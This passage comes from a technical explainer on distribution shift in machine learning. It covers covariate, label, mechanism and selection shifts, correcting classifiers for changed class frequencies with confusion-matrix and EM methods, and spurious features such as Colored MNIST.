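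Handwriting has the same problem. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, point out that a brain state, not the label "7", causes the hand to move. The label covers many brain states, including the intention to write a 7 with a dash through it. In a country where people cross their sevens, P(image|7) is different even though hands work the same way there.

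### Where the change enters the graph

Butler and colleagues add a node S for the environment to the causal graph. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's distribution, given its other causes, may differ between environments. In the table, V is a confounder and R records whether a case gets into the dataset.

| Shift | Causal graph | What changes | Conditional of Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|
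| Covariate shift | S → X → Y | distribution of the inputs | stays the same |
| Label shift | S → Y → X | class frequencies | changes, unless X reveals Y exactly |
| Mechanism shift, causal task | X → Y ← S | how X produces Y | changes |
| Mechanism shift, anticausal task | Y → X ← S | how Y produces X | usually changes |
| Changed confounder | S → V, V → X, V → Y | distribution of V | usually changes |
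| Selection of cases | X → R ← Y | which cases enter the data | changes, unless R depends on X alone |

One would expect covariate shift when X causes Y and only the distribution of inputs changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls it the natural assumption in that setting and gives the example of a model that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The pictures change while the correct label for any given picture stays the same. Label shift is the corresponding case for anticausal tasks, as in the hospital with 1% prevalence. The names vary in the literature. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, call label shift "prior shift", and many researchers use "concept shift" when P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not.

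In a mechanism shift, the process that turns the cause into the effect changes. A revised treatment protocol changes the outcome for patients with the same features, which alters P(Y|X) directly. A new scanner produces different images of the same disease, which alters P(X|Y) and, through it, P(Y|X).

**A changed confounder.** Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, studied diagnosis where a patient characteristic V influences both the disease Y and the measurement X. Their example is body mass index, which can contribute to an enlargement of the heart's left ventricle and also affects the electrocardiogram that doctors use to detect it. The joint distribution is P(V) P(Y|V) P(X|Y,V). Suppose that only P(V) changes, because the new hospital has heavier patients. Bayes' rule gives

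P(Y|X,V) = P(Y|V) P(X|Y,V) / Σᵧ P(y|V) P(X|y,V).

P(V) does not appear, so a model that uses both the electrocardiogram and the body mass index remains correct. A model that uses only the electrocardiogram has learned

P(Y|X) = Σᵥ P(Y|X,v) P(v|X),

an average over patients of different weights, and the shares in that average have changed. In one simulation, a high X indicated disease when V was 0, and a low X indicated disease when V was 1. The predictor without V learned from a population in which 40% had V = 1, and did worse than guessing once that share exceeded 80%. The predictor with V lost nothing to the shift. Blaas and colleagues chose these numbers to make the failure severe. With other numbers, a large change in V made almost no difference to either predictor. They also found that including V can backfire if it merely correlates with the disease without causing it.

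**Selection of cases.** Amos Storkey catalogued the ways in which training and test sets can differ in the opening chapter of *Dataset shift in machine learning* (Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, 2009). According to the summary by Schölkopf and colleagues, he covered the simple cases and also several in which P(cause) and P(effect|cause) both change. One is the changed confounder, where the datasets come from different values of a common cause. The others involve selection, either by a common effect of the two variables or by a consequence of the effect. Bayes' rule shows what selection does to the conditional:

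P(y|x, selected) = P(y|x) · P(selected|x, y) / P(selected|x).

Selection that depends only on X leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. This is covariate shift, and it can happen in anticausal tasks too. Selection that depends only on Y leaves P(X|Y) unchanged, which is label shift. Selection that depends on both X and Y can change both conditionals and both marginals.

Suppose a clinic keeps the records of everyone who is sick or tests positive, but only one in ten of the healthy people who test negative, because the rest never come back. Of the original 1,000 people, 271 remain. Although the test's chemistry has not changed, its false positive rate among these people seems to be 53% instead of 10%, and the chance of disease after a negative result seems to be 11% instead of 1.2%.

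The term "selection bias" can mislead. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) defines "individual selection bias" as a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed. This is covariate shift, and it excludes the most harmful cases, where selection changes P(Y|X).

### Why covariate shift and label shift exclude each other

Apart from one special case, covariate shift and label shift can both hold only if the joint distribution of inputs and labels is the same in training and deployment. Covariate shift assumes that P(y | x) stays the same, while label shift assumes that P(x | y) does.

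Write P for the training distribution and P′ for the deployment distribution, and assume that deployment contains no values that were absent from training. Under covariate shift, P′(x, y) = P′(x) P(y|x). Dividing by P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) gives

P′(x, y) / P(x, y) = P′(x) / P(x).

Under label shift, P′(x, y) = P′(y) P(x|y), and dividing by P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y) gives

P′(x, y) / P(x, y) = P′(y) / P(y).

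If both hold, then P′(x)/P(x) = P′(y)/P(y) for every pair of values that occurs together in training.

In the disease example, some people with a positive test are sick and some are healthy, so both states of health have the same ratio c of new to old probability as the positive result. Then P′(sick) + P′(healthy) = c · [P(sick) + P(healthy)]. Both sums equal 1, so c = 1 and the prevalence has not changed. P(X|Y) has not changed either, by assumption, so the joint distribution is also the same.

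The general proof works the same way. In it, x and y are linked whenever they occur together, and the support is connected if the links join all the values, directly or through other values. Linked values have equal ratios, so when the support is connected, every ratio equals the same constant, which must be 1 because probabilities add up to 1.

With a perfect test, sick people always test positive and healthy people always test negative, so prevalence can change without changing either the probability of disease given the result or the probability of the result given disease. With a nearly perfect test, the probability of disease given a positive result changes only modestly. If the hit rate is 99.9% and the false positive rate is 0.1%, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% lowers that probability from 99.1% to 91.0%. For a test whose hit rate is only nine times its false positive rate, the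 same change lowers it from 50% to 8.3%. Changes in class frequencies therefore matter less when the input almost determines the class, as a clear photograph of a dog does.

### One signature, several causes

Since the two assumptions exclude each other, anyone who adapts a model has to choose, and the data may not help. Suppose the share of positive tests at a hospital rises from 18% to 26%, and nobody has recorded any diagnoses yet. At least three stories fit:

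| What happened | Chance of disease after a positive test |
|---|---|
| The prevalence doubled to 20% | 69% |
| A faulty batch of tests raised the false positive rate to 19% | 35% |
| Outside doctors now send in everyone who tested positive, but only 62% of those who tested negative | 50% |

The three hospitals have identical test results. In the first, the model's estimate of 50% is too low, and correcting it requires working out the new prevalence. In the second, the estimate is too high, and the remedy is to replace the tests. In the third, which is a case of covariate shift, the estimate is still correct.

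Recorded diagnoses would distinguish these explanations, but they may still not show why P(Y|X) changed. Butler and colleagues list a changed mechanism, a shift in a hidden confounder and selection as causes that can produce the same statistical pattern but need different solutions. In their fictional example, a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, works well at the hospital where it was developed but fails at another. The inputs are distributed differently at the second hospital, so the researchers reweight the training data to match, with little success. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which records different numbers for the same patient, so the solution is to calibrate the equipment.

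*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that starts coming up heads 75% of the time. Something could be turning half of the tails into heads, or it could be turning all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. No number of further tosses would distinguish the two explanations. But the probability that a coin now showing heads originally showed heads is 2/3 under the first explanation and 1/3 under the second, which matters to anyone who wants to undo the change.

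### Refitting when the conditional has not moved

Even under pure covariate shift, a model of limited capacity may need refitting, because it fits best where its training inputs are dense.

Suppose that Y = X² exactly, but the model can only fit straight lines. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the lowest squared error is x − 1/6. For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is 3x − 13/6. At x = 2, where the true value is 4, the line fitted between 0 and 1 gives 1.83 and the line fitted between 1 and 2 gives 3.83, although the relation between X and Y is the same in both ranges.

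The expected loss weights each input by P(x). A fully flexible model can fit each input well regardless of its weight, but a straight line has to trade accuracy at one input against accuracy at another, so P(x) determines where it fits well.

Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each training example's loss by P′(x)/P(x), so that the weighted average estimates the loss in deployment. It needs training examples in the region where the deployment inputs fall. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and all the deployment inputs between 1 and 2, there are no relevant examples to reweight. It also assumes that P(Y|X) is the same in training and deployment, which is why it failed at the fictional hospital with the different monitors.

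### How often P(Y|X) moves in practice

The best count comes from tabular data, which has one row per case. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues used five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another, using 22 algorithms and more than 86,000 model configurations.

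To find out what had gone wrong, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). One can compare P(Y|X) in two places only for inputs that occur in both. The method therefore weights inputs in proportion to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the input densities in the two places. This weight is large only where both densities are. Over these shared inputs, the method compares the model's error on outcomes from the old place with its error on outcomes from the new one. The difference is the part of the performance drop due to the change in P(Y|X), and the rest is due to the change in P(X).

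Liu and colleagues report on 169 pairs of a training source and a target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. A change in P(Y|X) was the main reason in 80% of them according to the paper's introduction, and in 87.2% according to its results section. In 70.2% of the pairs, it accounted for more than 60% of the loss. They also examined seven pairs in detail:

| Prediction task | Trained → tested | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to the conditional of Y given X | R² |
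|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

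R² measures how well a model's accuracy in the training setting predicts its accuracy in the new one, across all the algorithms. It is high in the two rows where the change in P(X) caused most of the loss of accuracy. In the other rows, accuracy in the training setting was a poor basis for choosing the best model for the new one.

Liu and colleagues created the covariate shift in the last row artificially, to have one to study. They drew 80% of the training data from people aged 25 or younger and 80% of the test data from older people. The loss of 11.2 points with no measured change in P(Y|X) suggests that limited models are a practical problem too.

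The 80% describes pairs with a large loss of accuracy, mostly between places that differ a lot, so it is not the share of all deployments in which P(Y|X) changes. Liu and colleagues also looked at five common benchmarks in which a model learns from the largest demographic group, such as white men, and then predicts for the smallest, such as non-white women. The model's error was close to the lowest that the same kind of model could reach when fitted directly to the smaller group, which suggests that P(Y|X) was fairly similar in the two groups.

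Income is an awkward case for the theory of causal and anticausal learning. Education and occupation are largely causes of income, so the task is mostly causal and P(Y|X) ought to be stable. Liu and colleagues suspect missing variables, such as local economic conditions that the census form does not record. Write U for such a variable. Then

P(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X,u) P(u|X),

and a different economy changes the left side even if P(Y|X,U) is the same everywhere. U does not have to influence X for this to happen, so it need not be a confounder. Schölkopf and colleagues allowed for something similar when they noted that the function in a mechanism can stay the same while its unobserved noise differs between datasets. The stability of causal tasks is therefore a promise about mechanisms with all their important causes included, and a row in a spreadsheet usually omits some. Images are different, according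 to Liu and colleagues, because the pixels usually contain most of what one needs to determine the label, and a person typically assigned the label by looking at them.

Later work supports this finding, though some of it comes from the same group. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) enlarged the comparison to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind, and algorithms designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 shifts between places in three census datasets and likewise attributes them to missing variables and hidden confounders. The evidence on change over time is less clear. In the one example above, the change was mostly in P(X). *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal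 Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) reports that neural networks for tabular data often deteriorate over time, but it does not separate the effects of changes in P(X) and P(Y|X).

Medicine has no comparable count. Butler and colleagues state that joint shifts, in which several parts of P(X, Y) change at once, are "more common than not in healthcare", but they support this with examples rather than a tally. The claim is plausible because a new hospital tends to bring different patients, equipment and referral habits at the same time. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed more than 82 studies and sorted them by the type of shift they address. This indicates which shifts researchers study, which may differ from the shifts that occur in hospitals. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues consider it an open question when anyone can reliably identify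 stable mechanisms if imaging protocols, annotation practices and disease frequencies all change at once.

Some medical shifts also make it hard to tell whether the correct label for a patient has changed or the label's meaning has. When the official definition of sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, the labels in the records changed even though the patients did not. A model trained on the old records still predicts sepsis by the old definition. Similarly, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on those records would have learned to label COVID-19 as pneumonia, and its test score on records from the same months would not have revealed the problem.

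## Correcting for changed class frequencies

At the hospital with 1% prevalence, the model gives every patient with a positive test a 50% chance of disease, when the correct figure is 8.3%. The hospital can correct this without diagnosing anyone, as long as the problem is label shift, with P(X|Y) the same as before. It first estimates the new class frequencies P′(Y) from its unlabelled test results, and then adjusts the model's outputs to them, which is the easier step.

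### Adjusting the outputs to known frequencies

Bayes' rule holds in training and in deployment:

P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y),  P′(x|y) = P′(y|x) P′(x) / P′(y).

Under label shift the two left sides are equal. Equating the right sides and solving for the new conditional gives

P′(y|x) = P(y|x) · [P′(y) / P(y)] · [P(x) / P′(x)].

The last factor is the same for every y, so it only rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Writing w(y) for the ratio P′(y)/P(y),

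P′(y|x) = w(y) P(y|x) / Σᵧ w(y) P(y|x).

At the new hospital, w(sick) = 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and w(healthy) = 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. For a positive test the model outputs 50% for each state, so the corrected chance of disease is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.55) = 8.3%, which is the correct value there. The correction divides the odds of disease by 11, whatever the test result.

Class frequencies can differ between training and deployment even though nothing in the world has changed. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a case-control study, where researchers deliberately recruit as many sick people as healthy ones. A model trained on such data learns a prevalence of 50% that exists only in the study. Image datasets often have the same problem, because their makers include equal numbers of each kind of object.

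The ratios w(y) can also serve as importance weights for retraining the model, replacing the P′(x)/P(x) used for covariate shift. This works because P(x, y) w(y) = P(x|y) P′(y) = P′(x, y). In the original group of 1,000 people, the 90 sick people who tested positive then count as 9, and the 90 healthy people who tested positive count as 99, which match the numbers at the new hospital.

For an ideal model, retraining with importance weights and adjusting the outputs lead to the same predictions. In practice, retraining requires the original data, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) cites evidence that importance weighting works less well than expected in deep neural networks. Adjusting the outputs takes one line of arithmetic, but any errors in the original probabilities carry over.

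### When unlabelled inputs determine the new frequencies

Usually nobody knows P′(Y). Under label shift, however, the distribution of deployment inputs is a mixture of the old class distributions in new proportions:

P′(x) = Σᵧ P(x|y) P′(y).

Unlabelled inputs give the left side of the equation, P′(x), and the training data give P(x|y), so only P′(y) is unknown. There is no such equation for a causal task whose mechanism has changed, which is why Wu and colleagues found that unlabelled inputs cannot correct the predictor in that case.

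Solving the equation requires that P(X|Y) has stayed fixed and that the training data contain every class that occurs in deployment. A model trained on records from 2019 has no P(x|y) for COVID-19, so the method would distribute those patients among the diseases in its training data.

Finally, the conditional must be injective, meaning that two different sets of class frequencies never produce the same distribution of inputs. A test that comes out positive equally often in the sick and the healthy fails this condition. With more than two classes, the condition can fail even when every class has a different rate of positives. Suppose a test is positive in 90% of patients with bacterial pneumonia, 50% of those with viral pneumonia and 10% of the healthy. If 18% of all tests are positive, then 10% of the patients could have bacterial pneumonia and the rest be healthy, or 20% could have viral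 pneumonia and the rest be healthy. The test can't distinguish these cases because the viral rate is the average of the other two. A group of viral patients therefore produces the same share of positives as a group that is half bacterial and half healthy. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) states the condition as linear independence, which means that no class's distribution of inputs may be a weighted combination of the others.

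Injectivity is the one condition that the model's developers can check in advance, because it only involves the training distribution.

### The confusion-matrix method

Images have far too many possible values of x for anyone to estimate P(x|y) directly. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, get round this by replacing the input with a classifier's verdict on it. The verdict depends only on the input, so if P(X|Y) has not changed, the classifier gives each verdict equally often for each true class as before. A confusion matrix records these frequencies. For k classes it gives k equations with k unknowns:

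P′(verdict i) = Σⱼ P(verdict i | class j) P′(class j).

If the disease test is the classifier and 10.8% of its results are positive, the equation is 0.108 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so the prevalence p is (0.108 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1%.

The full procedure is:

1. Split the labelled data in two and train a classifier on the first half.
2. Run it on the second half and record the confusion matrix.
3. Run it on the unlabelled deployment inputs and record the share of each verdict.
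4. Solve the equations for the ratios w(y), unless the matrix is close to singular (the equations barely determine an answer), in which case leave every ratio at 1.
5. Set negative ratios to zero and retrain the classifier with these importance weights.

The correction works even if the classifier is biased or often wrong, because the confusion matrix measures its errors and the equations account for them. The matrix must have full rank, however, which is the injectivity condition applied to the classifier's predictions. If the classifier cannot separate some classes, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging them. This is safe when the predictions have the same distribution for each of the merged classes. The two kinds of pneumonia could not be merged safely, because how often the merged class tests positive would depend on its mix.

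The idea is older than machine learning on images. Saerens and colleagues already called it the standard procedure, and Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a version in 1966. They added a guarantee. With n labelled examples for the confusion matrix and m unlabelled inputs, the squared error of the estimated ratios is, with high probability, at most

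(C/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where C is a constant, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared true ratios, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. σ is zero if the classifier cannot distinguish the classes at all. The error therefore shrinks with more data of both kinds, and grows when the classifier is poor or the shift is large.

The constants matter a lot for rare diseases. In the disease example, if the hit rate and false positive rate are known exactly, the standard error of the prevalence estimated from m test results is √(0.108 × 0.892/m)/0.8. With 1,000 results, that is 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence. Nearly one time in five, the share of positives would fall below 10% and the estimated prevalence would be negative. With 100,000 results, the standard error is 0.12 points. The divisor is the hit rate minus the false positive rate, so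 for a test with rates of 50% and 40% it would be 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the estimate would be much noisier.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, they compared it with a method that matches whole distributions of images. The competing method's computing time grew with the cube of the sample size, so they could run it on at most 8,000 examples. Its error also fell more slowly. Their method did worse than the baseline when the dataset was extremely small, because it sets aside half the labelled data for the confusion matrix.

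### The expectation-maximisation method

A verdict of "sick" is the same whether the classifier gave a probability of 51% or 99%. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the probabilities themselves. It looks for the class frequencies that make the unlabelled inputs most likely, and alternates between two steps, starting from the training frequencies:

- Correct the model's output for every new input with the formula above, using the current guess for P′(Y).
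- Average the corrected outputs over all new inputs, and take the average as the next guess.

Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that the problem came from classifying land cover in remote-sensing images. The proportions of forest, farmland and town vary from one image to the next and are unknown beforehand.

At the hospital, the first guess is 10%. The outputs are then 50% for the 10.8% of patients who tested positive and 1.2% for the rest, for an average of 6.5%. Correcting the outputs for a prevalence of 6.5% gives 38% and 0.8%, which average 4.8%. The next guess is 3.9%, the tenth is 2.0%, and after a few dozen rounds the guesses settle at 1%. For a yes/no test, this is a slow way to solve the same equation as before. When the model gives a wide range of probabilities, the method can use more information than the confusion matrix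 does, and it may converge faster. In one of Saerens and colleagues' experiments, five rounds were always enough.

They warned that the procedure might get stuck at a local maximum, a guess better than its neighbours but not the best. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that this cannot happen, because the log-likelihood is a concave function of the class frequencies.

Saerens and colleagues also tried both methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases of each class and tested them on data where one class made up only 20%:

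| Dataset | Estimated share: expectation-maximisation | Estimated share: confusion matrix | Accuracy before correction | After expectation-maximisation | After confusion matrix | With the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

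The correction recovered most of the available accuracy, and the choice of method made little difference. A better estimate of the class frequencies improves accuracy only if it changes the predicted class for some patients.

### Why calibration matters

Expectation-maximisation treats the model's outputs as the true P(Y|X) in the training population, but neural networks often produce overconfident probabilities. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of two classes, A and B, is right 80% of the time on each but always assigns 95% probability to its prediction. In deployment 90% of the cases are A, so the model predicts A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them. Using the true 80% accuracy gives the correct share of A, (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%. Expectation-maximisation relies on the 95% instead and gives (0.74 − 0.05)/0.9 = 77%. The confusion-matrix method avoids this error because it uses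 the model's measured accuracy on each class, not its output probabilities.

Garg and colleagues derive the error in the estimated share of class A for an example of this type, with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions. The error is (a − c)(2π − 1)/(2c − 1), where a is how often the model is right, c is its confidence and π is the true share of class A in deployment. The error is zero if the model is calibrated (a = c) or if the classes remain equally common in deployment, and it grows with the size of the shift.

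Alexandari and colleagues measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10, using ten trained networks and drawing new class frequencies at random for each trial. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, which makes it less confident overall but may leave its probabilities biased towards some classes. Their bias-corrected version also adds a separate constant to each class's score. The table shows the median squared error of the estimated ratios under severe shifts, with 8,000 held-out labelled examples and 8,000 unlabelled ones. The confusion matrix is the "soft" kind, which averages predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted classes.

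| Calibration | Expectation-maximisation | Soft confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

Without calibration, expectation-maximisation did almost nine times worse than the confusion-matrix method, but with bias correction it did almost five times better. This pattern did not hold on every dataset. On retinal photographs, with the share of healthy eyes reduced from 73% to 50%, expectation-maximisation had the smaller error even without calibration. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a regularised version of the confusion-matrix method performed best when the shifts were mild and data plentiful.

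Garg and colleagues attribute the advantage of the calibrated version to its finer probabilities. A confusion matrix can also calibrate a model, by replacing each predicted class with the true class frequencies among the held-out examples that received that prediction. The resulting probabilities are calibrated but coarse, because all cases with the same predicted class get the same ones. When Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on these coarse probabilities, it did about as well as the ordinary confusion-matrix method, so the choice between maximising a likelihood and solving equations makes little difference.

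The error of the maximum-likelihood estimate has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of unlabelled inputs. The other is proportional to the model's calibration error, and reducing it takes more labelled data from the training population or a better calibration method, not more unlabelled inputs. Calibration alone is not sufficient. If 10% of patients in the training population are sick, a model that outputs 10% for every patient is calibrated, but its outputs have the same distribution in the sick and the healthy, so they contain no information about a new prevalence.

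All these experiments create label shift by resampling a dataset so that some classes become rarer, which keeps P(X|Y) fixed. They are good evidence about which estimator to use when label shift holds, but not about how often it holds in real deployments.

### Frequencies that keep changing

Prevalence can change with the seasons, so a correction made at installation may not stay accurate. Lipton and colleagues left this case to future work, but noted that using a longer window of recent inputs makes estimates less noisy and more out of date. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 patients a week while the prevalence rises by half a percentage point a week. An estimate from the latest week has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Averaging over 16 weeks reduces this to roughly 0.3, but the estimate then lags the current prevalence by 3.75 points. A window of about three weeks is best here, but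 the hospital can only work that out if it knows how fast the prevalence is changing.

Correcting when the class frequencies haven't changed adds noise for no benefit. Saerens and colleagues saw a small loss of accuracy in that case, and proposed applying the correction only if a likelihood-ratio test finds a significant change. In their main simulation, the test found a significant change in all ten runs at every changed frequency and in none of the ten runs where the frequencies stayed the same. Lipton and colleagues similarly suggest checking first whether the distribution of predicted labels has changed.

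One approach to spurious features is to train across several environments to find a predictor that works in all of them. Changing class frequencies also complicate this approach, because in an anticausal task P(Y|X) changes with the class frequencies even when it is based on a sound feature. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports success with the approach on an anticausal task, predicting a film's genre from its plot description, but with the condition that class proportions must be stable across environments, as they were in the paper's balanced data.

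### When the test has changed too

Suppose the new hospital's prevalence is 1%, as before, but 15% of healthy patients test positive instead of 10%, perhaps because many of them have recently had a vaccine that interferes with the test. The share of positives is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.15 = 15.75%. The confusion-matrix method still uses a false positive rate of 10%, so it gives a prevalence of (0.1575 − 0.1)/0.8 = 7.2%. The corrected chance of disease after a positive test is then 0.9 × 0.072/0.1575 = 41%, while the true chance is 0.009/0.1575 = 5.7%.

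Expectation-maximisation gives the same answer, and more data only make it more precise. With a million test results, the standard error of the 7.2% estimate is about 0.05 percentage points, but that includes only sampling noise, not the error caused by the wrong assumption.

In this example the correction at least moves the model's output in the right direction, from 50% to 41%, but it can also make the output worse. The faulty batch of tests in the earlier example raised the share of positives from 18% to 26% while the prevalence stayed at 10%. The method would estimate that the prevalence had doubled and raise the output from 50% to 69%, although the correct output had fallen to 0.09/0.26 = 35%.

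The size of the error depends on which class has changed. Suppose the prevalence is 1% and the test catches only 60% of the sick because they are tested at an earlier stage of the disease. Then 10.5% of results are positive, and the method infers a prevalence of 0.6% and a 5.4% chance of disease after a positive test. The true chance is 5.7%. The error is small because the sick contribute so few of the inputs. A change among the healthy matters much more, since each extra percentage point of false positives adds about 1.2 points to the inferred prevalence.

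*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) proves convergence rates for a family of estimators that includes the maximum-likelihood one, and shows that they are robust to outliers and contamination. This robustness is useful if a few results in the data are corrupt, but it does not remove the difficulty caused by the extra false positives. Although these are only about 5% of all test results, they make the disease look seven times as common as it is.

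### What unlabelled data can reveal

With a yes/no test, the share of positives shows that something other than the prevalence has changed only if it is below 10% or above 90% by more than chance could explain. Such a share would imply a negative prevalence or one above 100%, whereas any share between 10% and 90% fits some prevalence perfectly.

Comparing the share of positives with its old value does not help much either. If the prevalence falls to 1% while the false positive rate rises to 17.3%, the share of positives stays at 18%. The comparison then shows no change, even though the model still outputs a probability of 50% when the true probability is 5%.

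Richer inputs allow a real check, because they give more equations than there are unknown frequencies. Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the training inputs by the estimated ratios w(y) and comparing them with the deployment inputs. If label shift holds, the two should match up to sampling error. Say the disease test distinguishes weak from strong positives:

| | Negative | Weak positive | Strong positive |
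|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Healthy, in training | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Healthy, after the vaccine | 85% | 13% | 2% |

The overall share of positives is again 15.75%, so the hospital would estimate a prevalence of 7.2%. At that prevalence, 6.9% of all results should be strong positives, but only 2.7% are. The hospital can conclude that P(X|Y) has changed, but it can't tell what P′(Y|X) now is.

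The check fails if healthy patients' results have come to resemble those of sick patients. Suppose the vaccine produces 85% negatives, 8.75% weak positives and 6.25% strong positives in healthy patients. Replacing one in sixteen healthy patients with a sick patient would have the same effect on the results. The hospital's results then have the same distribution as those of a hospital with an unchanged test and a prevalence of 7.2%, so no analysis of unlabelled results can distinguish the two. In general, unlabelled inputs can be evidence against label shift only if their distribution is not a mixture of the class distributions from training.

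Telling the two hospitals apart requires information beyond those results, such as knowledge of the vaccine or a few diagnoses. Diagnosing 20 patients with a positive test can be enough, because the model corrected to a prevalence of 7.2% predicts that about eight of them are sick, while a doctor who examined them would find about one.

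## Features whose correlation with the answer does not last

The disease test is a sound input because the disease produces its result. Most real inputs also contain features that have nothing to do with the disease but correlate with it in the training data. For example, an X-ray may carry the mark of a scanner used in the ward for the most serious cases. Such a feature is spurious if its correlation with Y comes from a link that need not hold in deployment. A model lowers its training loss by using the feature, then fails where the link does not hold.

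### How an irrelevant attribute becomes predictive

Let Z be an attribute that should not influence the prediction. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways Z and the label Y can become correlated without either causing the other.

A feature can correlate with the answer because a confounder affects both. Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, based on its text. Books tend to get more positive reviews than other products, and people who buy books may also be quicker to click "helpful". Positive reviews then collect more votes even if their tone has no effect on readers. On a site that sells few books, the correlation is weaker.

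The other is selection. Suppose a model predicts a film's rating from the text of a review, and the dataset only includes films with at least 100 reviews. Romantic comedies reach that number whether or not they are good, but few bad horror films do. If there are 1,000 films of each genre, half of them good, the dataset might contain all the romantic comedies, all 500 good horror films and 50 of the bad ones. Then 91% of horror films in the dataset are good, compared with 50% of all horror films, so the word "zombie" in a review is evidence of quality only in the dataset.

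A model whose only input is the genre therefore learns to output 91% for horror films. Across all horror films, that output has an expected log loss of 1.247, compared with 0.693 for an output of 50%.

### Colored MNIST

The standard example comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, who coloured the handwritten digits of MNIST as follows:

1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is 0–4 and the label 1 if it is 5–9.
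2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colour with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Here the label itself produces the spurious feature, without a confounder or selection, but this affects training in the same way. The shape of the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. When shape and colour disagree in the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule uses colour alone. In the test environment, colour is correct in less than 4% of disagreements.

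Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on these images:

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The 87.4% is higher than the 85% that any rule based on shape and colour can reach, so the network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. Memorisation did not cause the low test score, though, because even a perfect learner with unlimited data would rely on colour and score 10%.

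### Using only the causes

One proposal is to predict Y only from its direct causes, because the mechanism that produces Y should stay the same when other variables change.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ := noise with variance σ²

Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

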